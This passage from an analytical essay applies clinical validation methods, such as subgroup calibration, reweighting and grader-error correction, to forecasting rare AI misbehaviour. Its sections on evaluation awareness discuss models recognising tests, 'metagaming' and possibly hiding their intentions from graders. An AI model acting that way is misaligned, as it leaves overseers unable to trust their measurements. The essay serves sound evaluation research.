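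The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

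### The successor model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) noted that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals could also retrain the new version on their own patients' data. Epic pointed out in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies in Patel and colleagues' review had mostly tested its first-generation models.

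Three studies support Epic's claim that the new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems, where it outperformed the first version on every measure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it in nine hospitals of another system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local retraining, in three hospitals around Boston.

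| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Retrained locally | Yes | Yes | No |
| c statistic per encounter | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 0.86 |
| c statistic per prediction | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) | 0.84 (sepsis within 8 hours, consensus definition) | 0.62 (sepsis within 8 hours) |

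The last two rows differ because a hospital stay contains many predictions. For the analysis per encounter, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had it. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. There were about six false alerts for each correct one when counted per encounter and 24 when counted per prediction. An AI developer must similarly choose whether to report misbehaviour per reply, per conversation or per user.

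The meaning of a score still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would need an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the expected calibration error was 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition, which is larger than the share of encounters that involved sepsis (1.2% to 2.9%).

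Wong and colleagues followed the TRIPOD+AI checklist and included a calibration plot for each site. But for groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, they compared only c statistics, sepsis rates and typical scores. Researchers can therefore follow the checklist without checking subgroup calibration.

The multicentre test again came after wide adoption. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, six months before Wong and colleagues published their results. Dutta and colleagues show that a hospital can follow a better order by testing the model first. The model scored patients in the background for almost six months, without showing clinicians the results, before the hospitals considered using it.

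### How the mix of cases alters calibration

The nine-hospital comparison suggests that a model's performance depends partly on which patients a hospital treats. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of some complication for every patient, but the true risk is 8% for patients without cancer and 28% for patients with it. Researchers test the model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and want to know how well it would perform at a second hospital, where 40% of patients have cancer.

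| | Without cancer | With cancer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Observed events | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Share of the second hospital's patients | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.67 | 4 | |
| Weighted observed events | 48 | 112 | 160 |

In the sample, the O/E ratio is 1, because the errors for the two kinds of patient cancel out. In the second hospital, they would not. Researchers can estimate the result there by giving each patient a weight:

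weight = share of this kind of patient in the target population ÷ share in the sample

For patients with cancer, the weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, so each counts as four people. The weighted sample has 160 events where the model predicts 100, an O/E ratio of 1.6. The researchers found this error without observing any outcomes in the second hospital, because they only needed to know what proportion of its patients have cancer.

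A change in the mix of patients can harm calibration when a model gives the same prediction to people whose true risks differ, instead of giving each kind of patient the right risk. A forecast such as "10 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations" is an extreme example because it applies one number to every conversation.

Sperrin and colleagues recommend reweighting as one way to address a validation gap. When the weights must account for many characteristics, researchers can derive them from a "membership model", which uses a person's characteristics to estimate whether they belong to the sample or the target population. Groups with large weights are underrepresented in the sample.

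Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people count for many. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the example, this is 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 500 patients drawn from the second hospital.

The method also rests on two assumptions. Each kind of patient must have the same risk in both places, which would be false if the second hospital gave better cancer care. And every kind of case in the target population must also occur in the sample:

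if share in target population > 0, then share in sample > 0

Statisticians call this overlap, or positivity. Without it, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero. Suppose 5% of the second hospital's patients have had an organ transplant and the sample contains none. If the other 95% have an average risk of 16%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 15.2%, if no transplant patient has the complication, to 20.2%, if they all do. Adding more patients of the kinds already in the sample would not narrow that range.

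### Cases missing from every sample

AI developers can use the same method for some changes. If a company expects the share of its conversations in Portuguese to double after a launch in Brazil, it can give its existing Portuguese conversations more weight, provided the new users resemble the old ones. But some future uses have no counterpart in past data.

New tools are the clearest case, because a developer who first lets a model spend users' money has no earlier conversations in which it could do so. Even a small share of such use can invalidate a forecast of rare misbehaviour. Suppose a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations is exactly right for 99% of future use, and the remaining 1% involves the new tool. If the model misbehaves in one in 100 of those conversations, the overall rate is about 20 per 100,000, twice the forecast. If it misbehaves in all of them, the rate is about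 1,010 per 100,000. The hospital complication was common enough that the range stayed usable with 5% of cases missing, but for a rare outcome, missing even 1% makes the range too wide to be of much use.

New users may also have needs that earlier users did not. A model that becomes much better at chemistry will attract chemists, but the few chemistry questions in old conversations may come mostly from students. A developer who gave those questions more weight would forecast how the model responds to a larger number of students rather than to chemists.

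People who deliberately misuse a model violate both assumptions. Some of them appear in past conversations, but their requests suited the old model's weaknesses. Unlike a disease, they will search for the new model's weaknesses, trying different requests until something works, and may share what they find. So the risk within this group can change from week to week, even if its size stays the same.

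Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing even one is about 10%. They suggest including more conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for this with weights. This could find rare failures with far fewer simulated conversations, but only if old conversations can provoke them. They acknowledge that the method would still miss failures that only a new capability or tool makes possible.

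### Partial remedies

A developer could reply that it need not predict everything in advance, because it can release a model to a small share of users first and expand access only if the results match the forecast. This can work for fairly rare misbehaviour with a realistic number of conversations. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 conversations and the true rate is 20, a first stage of 100,000 conversations has about an 84% chance of producing at least 16 cases. If the forecast were correct, the chance of seeing that many would be less than 5%.

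However, the first stage would produce too few cases to check small groups. The first users also need to be a random sample, since volunteers and paying subscribers may differ from everyone else. People who intend to misuse the model could wait for wider access. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot withhold wider access afterwards.

Hospitals can make the first stage safer by running the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did. This works well for sepsis because patients' outcomes do not depend on a score that nobody sees. An AI developer could likewise have a new model answer live messages without showing users the answers. The developer would learn how the model replies to current users, but not how they would respond to those replies or what new things they would try.

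Replaying recent conversations has the same limit. It keeps the sample close to current use, but world events, seasons and new third-party tools can change what people ask. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled, and caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Developers could estimate how much such changes might reduce the accuracy of their forecasts. Clinical researchers use a method called internal–external validation, in which they develop a model with data from every hospital but one, test it on the hospital they left out, and repeat this for each hospital. An AI developer could do the same with past releases by forecasting misbehaviour for one language or tool using data from all the others. If the forecasts for omitted tools were typically wrong by a factor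 of five, readers would know to allow for at least that much error in a forecast for a new tool. This method would be a better guide to new languages and ordinary tools than to determined attackers.

The most defensible reply is to claim less. Following Sperrin and colleagues, a developer could state that its forecasts apply to, say, adults chatting in English or Spanish without tools, and list agents and other languages as untested. Readers could then check the claim. But people will still use a general-purpose model in untested ways, just as hospitals used Epic's model without local validation. A stated limit protects users only if the developer enforces it, for example by testing each new tool before switching it on. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers. The third premise can therefore hold for named uses that resemble recent ones, but it fails for new tools and for people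 who adapt their attacks to the model.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a sample with the right users, languages and tasks can be unrepresentative, because a language model can answer differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. Patients rarely cause this problem. Someone who knows they are in a study may eat better for a while, but they cannot choose whether a heart attack happens while they are being observed.

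Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as real use or an evaluation. Second, they used an automated monitor to search the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they used another monitor to search for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its overseers will judge or grade it.

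| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
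| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The classifier recognised nearly every traditional test, including private ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations often involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often, which is good evidence that replaying conversations does not add obvious clues.

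Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted, and neither shows that the model behaves differently as a result. The classifier was asked directly and could read the whole transcript, while the model doing the task had neither advantage. In the tests of cheating, the classifier recognised every transcript as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The true rate of awareness could be higher, since a model may notice a test without writing that down.

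A model that detects it is being tested might behave as it would otherwise, just as a student who recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. The danger that detection will distort the results is greatest in tests of propensity, where the model can easily give the answer the evaluator hopes for, and in tests of dangerous capabilities, where it could deliberately do badly.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. When GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test or its overseers, graders judged that this had influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment. This evidence depends on an interpretation of the model's written reasoning and does not measure how much the rate of misbehaviour changed. A more direct experiment would give a model the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested, such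 as the exam format, and compare how often it misbehaved.

Suppose such an experiment found that a model misbehaved in 200 of every 100,000 conversations that it took to be real, but only 10 of every 100,000 that it took to be tests. With the detection rates for GPT-5.2, the forecasts would be very different:

| | Share taken to be tests | Misbehaviour per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional test | 99% | 12 |
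| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 190 |
| Real use | 5.4% | 190 |

A forecast from the traditional test would have an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of about 16, while one from simulated deployment would be almost exactly right. Reweighting could not correct the traditional test, because conversations that the model classifies as real make up about 95% of actual use but only 1% of the test, so each would need a weight of about 95. Tests that the classifier recognised every time would contain no such conversations to reweight.

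Test recognition could also cause errors in particular subgroups. If a model behaved better whenever it classified a conversation as a test, students asking for homework help might see less misbehaviour than other users, because their requests look like exam questions. Evaluators could check for this by reporting, for each language and type of task, the share of test prompts and the share of real conversations that the model classifies as tests. A large difference between the two would be a reason not to rely on the forecast for that group.

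## Outcomes that are hard to label

Researchers can check a forecast only if someone has labelled the outcomes correctly, even when the sample matches the population of use. The fourth premise of the argument for borrowing clinical norms is that graders label outcomes equally well in each subgroup. A heart attack usually leaves clear evidence in hospital records, but graders have to judge whether a chatbot's reply was deceptive or hateful, and they may do this worse in some languages than in others.

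### How clinical studies label uncertain outcomes

Clinical researchers first choose a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. For a suspected tumour, this is usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue. When no single test is definitive, as with sepsis, a panel of specialists may review each patient's records.

Every patient should get the same reference standard. If pathologists examined only the tumours that a model rated risky, nobody would learn about the cancers it missed. The same problem arises when people check only the replies an AI grader has flagged.

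Assessors should also be blind to the predicted risk, because a doctor who knows that a patient scored highly may look harder for disease. TRIPOD+AI covers these precautions in items 8a to 8c.

Using several assessors reduces random mistakes. If three assessors are each wrong about 10% of patients, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%. If all three share the same misconception, the majority is still wrong about 10%.

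Researchers often measure agreement between two assessors with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The adjustment for chance matters most when the outcome is rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 1,000 replies, but only two replies are flagged by both. They agree on 98.4% of the replies because both passed nearly everything. Two graders who each flagged 1% at random would agree on about 98.0%, so kappa is only 0.19.

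### An algorithm calibrated for the wrong outcome

Careful assessment does not help if researchers have chosen the wrong outcome. American health systems use risk scores to select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

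The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the threshold for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

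The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could still reduce the care people receive.

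Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, their share rose to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

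Changing the outcome label greatly reduced the disparity between Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data and compared the 3% of patients with the highest predictions. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

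The original algorithm would have passed a validation study that used cost as its outcome and included a calibration plot for each race. More data would have made the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. A biased model can therefore pass a subgroup calibration check if the label has the same bias. Even the count of chronic conditions may be somewhat biased, since patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

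An AI developer could make the same mistake by using complaints to measure harmful replies. If people writing in one language complain half as often about equally harmful replies, a forecast of complaints could be perfectly calibrated in every language and still make harmful replies in that language look half as common as they are.

### How grader errors change a measured rate

A label can also be right in principle but wrong in many individual cases. Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless replies that it passes. If the true rate of misbehaviour is π, then

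observed rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

The first term counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. For a rare outcome, there are so many harmless replies that a tiny error rate among them can produce most of the flags. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful in each of two languages, and that the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 in both:

| Per 100,000 replies | First language | Second language |
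|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| Real cases flagged | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Total flagged | 19 | 59 |

Misbehaviour would seem three times as common in the second language, although the true rates are the same and the grader grades more than 99.9% of replies correctly in both languages.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation for the true rate:

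π = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the right specificity for each language, the formula gives 10 per 100,000 in both. If the developer measured specificity only in the first language and used it for both, the corrected rate in the second would be about 54 per 100,000, and the correction would widen the apparent gap from threefold to more than fivefold.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing models on a benchmark with known answers. He measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. A Gemma grader scored about 0.65 on mathematics answers from both models, but in biology it scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models in biology could make the worse one look better, with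 a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the truth.

### How reliable AI graders are

AI graders became popular partly because GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in early English-language results. Evidence from other languages is less encouraging. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The institutes gave two open models prompts about crime, privacy and similar subjects in ten languages, then compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human annotators.

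The grader and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. They disagreed on 5% or less in four languages, including English and Kiswahili. Humans found roughly 79% of all responses acceptable, so a grader that approved everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, which is not much worse than the Japanese result.

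The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The grader tended to accept these, so it would have made the models look safer than they were. The differences between languages are less certain, because some languages had few annotators and the institutes did not test every type of prompt in every language. The Cantonese test, for example, left out attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules, the type of prompt that caused the most disagreement in other languages.

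Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether LLM graders were consistent across languages. The average kappa for five models and 25 languages was about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it, but combining several graders helped. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers commonly relied on a single grader and trusted it too much.

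Newer graders may not close the gap between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless messages that can share the same offensive word. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, but the test messages are public, so others can check the result.

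Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only false alarms. A system that cannot process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it will rarely flag that language's speakers wrongly, but it will also fail to protect them.

AI graders may also favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude graders tended to score models from their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference among the graders it tested. An unadjusted preference is weak evidence of bias because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, the favoured models' answers may be better.

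In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders did, and blinding the graders to the models' names made little difference. A model may rank a certain style of answer higher even when the names are hidden.

AI graders' bias towards models from their own family may be small in safety tests. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that graders were modestly more lenient towards these models, but adjusting for this barely changed how the models compared. The leniency could still matter when a developer uses its own model to decide whether a rate of misbehaviour is low enough for release.

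### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Developers can improve AI grading by having people label a small random sample of the same replies. In prediction-powered inference, researchers use the sample to estimate the grader's average error, then adjust the result for the whole dataset:

corrected rate = machine rate in the full dataset + (human rate − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI grader flags 8% of 100,000 Portuguese replies. Native speakers label 1,000 of the replies and find 60 harmful. The grader flagged 70 of the same 1,000, including 55 of the 60 harmful ones. The corrected rate is 8% + (6% − 7%) = 7%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.9 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 6%, ±1.5 points, and it would take roughly 3,000 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate.

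This method assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if misbehaviour is more common in the sample than in the full dataset. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that problem as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If the grader is less accurate in Portuguese than in English, neither method lets a developer correct Portuguese results with English labels, so each language needs its own human-labelled sample.

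Both methods work poorly for rare outcomes. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, about 90% of random samples of 1,000 replies would contain no real cases. If the AI grader flagged 59 per 100,000 overall and the sample included one false alarm, prediction-powered inference would subtract 100 per 100,000 and give a negative rate.

Larger samples help only slowly. For a rare outcome, if people label m harmless replies to measure specificity, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is at least about

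√((1 − Sp) ÷ m) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With 10,000 labels and a specificity of 99.95%, that is 25 per 100,000, or two and a half times the rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing it to 2.5 per 100,000 would take a million labels.

Lee and colleagues also derive the conditions under which an AI grader with this correction is more precise than human labelling alone. If both kinds of error are equally common, a grader that is right 95% of the time helps only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. To help at a rate of 10 per 100,000, the grader would have to be wrong less than about once in 10,000 replies. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labelling.

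A better plan for rare outcomes is to have people review every flagged reply. In a dataset of 700,000 replies, a grader that flagged 59 per 100,000 would flag about 413, and reviewers could remove the 350 or so false alarms. This is feasible even in a dozen languages, if the developer can find native speakers.

Missed cases are harder to find. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the grader would miss about seven real cases among nearly 700,000 unflagged replies, and a random check of 10,000 would probably find none. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when no register lists every case of a disease, and they sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists:

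estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) ÷ cases on both

If one grader finds 60 real cases, another finds 50, and 30 cases are found by both, the estimated total is 100. The two graders found 80 between them, so about 20 remain undetected. This assumes that the graders miss cases independently. If the graders are two related AI models, they probably miss many of the same cases, which would make the estimate too low.

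### One grader before and after release

Williams and colleagues used the same grader for OpenAI's forecasts and for the outcomes. This makes sense, because a change of grader could look like a change in the model's behaviour. But if the forecast and observed rates agree, that shows only that the grader flagged similar shares of replies. The researchers describe their measurements as "validated but may be imperfect".

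Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 simulated replies but in 20 of every 100,000 real ones. The O/E ratio should be 2, but it depends on the grader:

| Grader | Forecast | Measured after release | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Misses 70% of cases, no false alarms | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Misses 10% of cases, specificity 99.95% | 59 | 68 | 1.15 |
| Misses 10% before release and 55% after, no false alarms | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

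A grader that always misses the same share of cases gives the right ratio between the two models' rates, although both rates are far too low. When real cases double, false alarms hide most of the increase because their number stays constant. A fall in sensitivity can hide the increase completely. Sensitivity could fall if the new model attracted users who write in languages the grader handles poorly.

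Deception could escape the grader both before and after release. Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect it, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If a model hid its intentions in both simulated and real conversations, the forecast and measured rates of deception would both be close to zero, and the forecast would look accurate.

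Using a second model as a grader is a partial check on the first. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to compare models from four companies and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with another grader, o3, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias. People who do not know which replies are simulated would provide a more independent check.

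### Outcomes that safeguards prevent

Some outcomes are missing because a safeguard prevented them, just as treatment prevents some of the heart attacks that a risk model predicts. Before using patients' later health to judge the score, Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect from the care programme. If the programme had greatly improved its members' health, later health would have been hard to use for this purpose.

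Suppose the model in an AI product writes 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and a filter blocks 80% of them, so users see 10. If the developer compared a correct forecast for the model alone with what users saw, the O/E ratio would be 0.2. A correct forecast for the whole product would have a ratio of 1, but that forecast would be far too low for another company that used the same model without the filter.

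Developers need to state whether a forecast includes the effect of safeguards and compare it with outcomes measured on the same basis. Sheahan and Carroll measured both simulated and real rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards in place, so their results apply to the product, not to the model alone.

An AI developer can record what the model wrote before the filter blocked it, whereas a doctor cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Graders can then check both the forecast for the model and the share of harmful replies that the filter stopped in each language. They still cannot observe what a blocked user would have asked next.

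### Outcomes that leave no trace

Developers cannot see some other harms because no record links them to the conversation. For example, a user may follow bad medical advice after closing the chat, or never discover that the model lied.

Developers can still validate a forecast of what the model writes, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice. This is narrower than a forecast of how many people come to harm. To learn more about harm, developers could follow up with users who consent, or run trials like the one by Bean and colleagues, in which people used language models to assess medical scenarios.

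Developers can test how well the grader detects hidden misbehaviour by planting known examples among ordinary conversations and counting how many it finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. The same test could check OpenAI's assumption that its search for new kinds of misbehaviour finds anything that occurs at least ten times. The planted examples should cover each important language. The test will overestimate sensitivity if real deception is subtler than the planted examples.

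### Catastrophes too rare or grave to wait for

Developers can't wait for enough mass-casualty attacks to validate a forecast of them, but they can test the steps that would lead to one. To build a weapon with a model's help, for example, someone would have to get past the model's safeguards, receive correct instructions and carry them out. Testers can measure how often attempts get past the safeguards, experts can check the answers, and volunteers can try harmless versions of the laboratory work.

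These steps are substitutes for the real outcome, as cost was for illness, and success on them may predict the danger better for some kinds of attacker than for others. Combining them into one estimate also requires an assumption about whether their failures are independent. When one in 100 harmful requests gets past a filter and one in 100 gets past a separate monitor, one in 10,000 would get past both if the failures were independent, but as many as one in 100 could if the same disguise works on both.

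Red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can measure this directly by trying each disguise against both safeguards at once, in every language the product supports. A developer could forecast the success rate and have a different team check the forecast before release. That would test the safeguards but would not show how many people will attack them or how skilled the attackers will be.

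## Reporting rules and release decisions

The fifth premise of the argument for borrowing clinical norms is that the results reach someone who can act on them. Otherwise, even accurate labels are of little use before release. The premise holds only if the report includes results for each subgroup and someone who reads it has the power to delay or change the launch.

### STREAM

The closest AI counterpart to TRIPOD+AI is STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

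| Group | What developers report |
|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | The capability tested, the kind of attacker it could help, the scores that would show the model has or lacks it, and a sample question |
| 2. Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, the source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| 3. Elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
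| 4. Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| 5. Baseline | How human experts did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| 6. Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so normally only 23 apply to a test. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. Like TRIPOD+AI, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

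The sixth group has no close equivalent in TRIPOD+AI. Under criterion 6(ii), developers state what evidence would have "falsified" their conclusion and whether they registered that interpretation in advance. In an invented example, before testing begins, a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes that any three of five results would move its model to a higher risk level. One of those results is testers getting past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.

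Under criterion 6(iv), developers state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before launch. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff had only hours or days before some past releases. A developer that reported allowing three hours would still receive full credit.

The next table compares STREAM with TRIPOD+AI on the points that matter most for subgroup calibration:

| | TRIPOD+AI | STREAM |
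|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Target population and users (3b) | Type of attacker and capability (1.i) |
| Sample size | A justification (10) | The number of questions (2.i) |
| Assessors | Qualifications and demographics (8b) | Qualifications, or the AI model used (2.iv-a, 2.v-a) |
| Blinding | Steps to keep assessors blind (8c) | Whether human grading was blind (2.iv-b) |
| Agreement between graders | No mention | A statistic such as kappa (2.iv-c, 2.v-c) |
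| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals (23a) | Confidence intervals or standard errors (4.ii) |
| Plans made in advance | The study protocol (18c) | Registered conditions for changing the conclusion (6.ii) |
| Results in subgroups | For any key subgroups (23a) | No criterion |
| Calibration | An example of a measure (12e) | No criterion |
| Time before release | No mention | Days or weeks allowed for review (6.iv) |

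So a report could earn full marks on STREAM without giving a result for any subgroup. Subgroup results matter for dangerous capabilities too. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory problems. Suppose a model correctly answers 19 of 20 questions about the technique an attacker needs most, but only 31 of 80 questions about everything else. Its overall score is 50%, so the developer would rule out the capability even though the model had nearly mastered that technique.

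STREAM includes forecasts whose calibration researchers could check. Under criterion 6(iii), developers predict how much better a model will perform as people find new ways of using it over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if its weights will be public. In one example, the developer expects performance on most chemical and biological tasks to rise about 1.3-fold within four months. No criterion requires developers to report later whether the forecast was right.

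### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, then settled disagreements with a third analyst's help and invited the companies to object.

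Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of these were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. No report included a sample question, gave full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test but only eight of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19. These shares, from about a quarter to just over half, are similar to some TRIPOD scores for medical articles, although the two scoring systems differ too much for a close comparison.

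Omissions can change what readers conclude. In the o3 report, both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has models solve problems in laboratory protocols, so the new model seemed no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later used their recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

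The reports also omitted different things. For the same test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. A developer could therefore improve its report considerably by including the kinds of information its competitors already disclose.

This study is a baseline, not a test of compliance, because the companies published all three reports before STREAM existed. The three researchers also helped write the standard. Reed and colleagues recommend scoring later reports the same way, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed.

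### Newer guidance for evaluators

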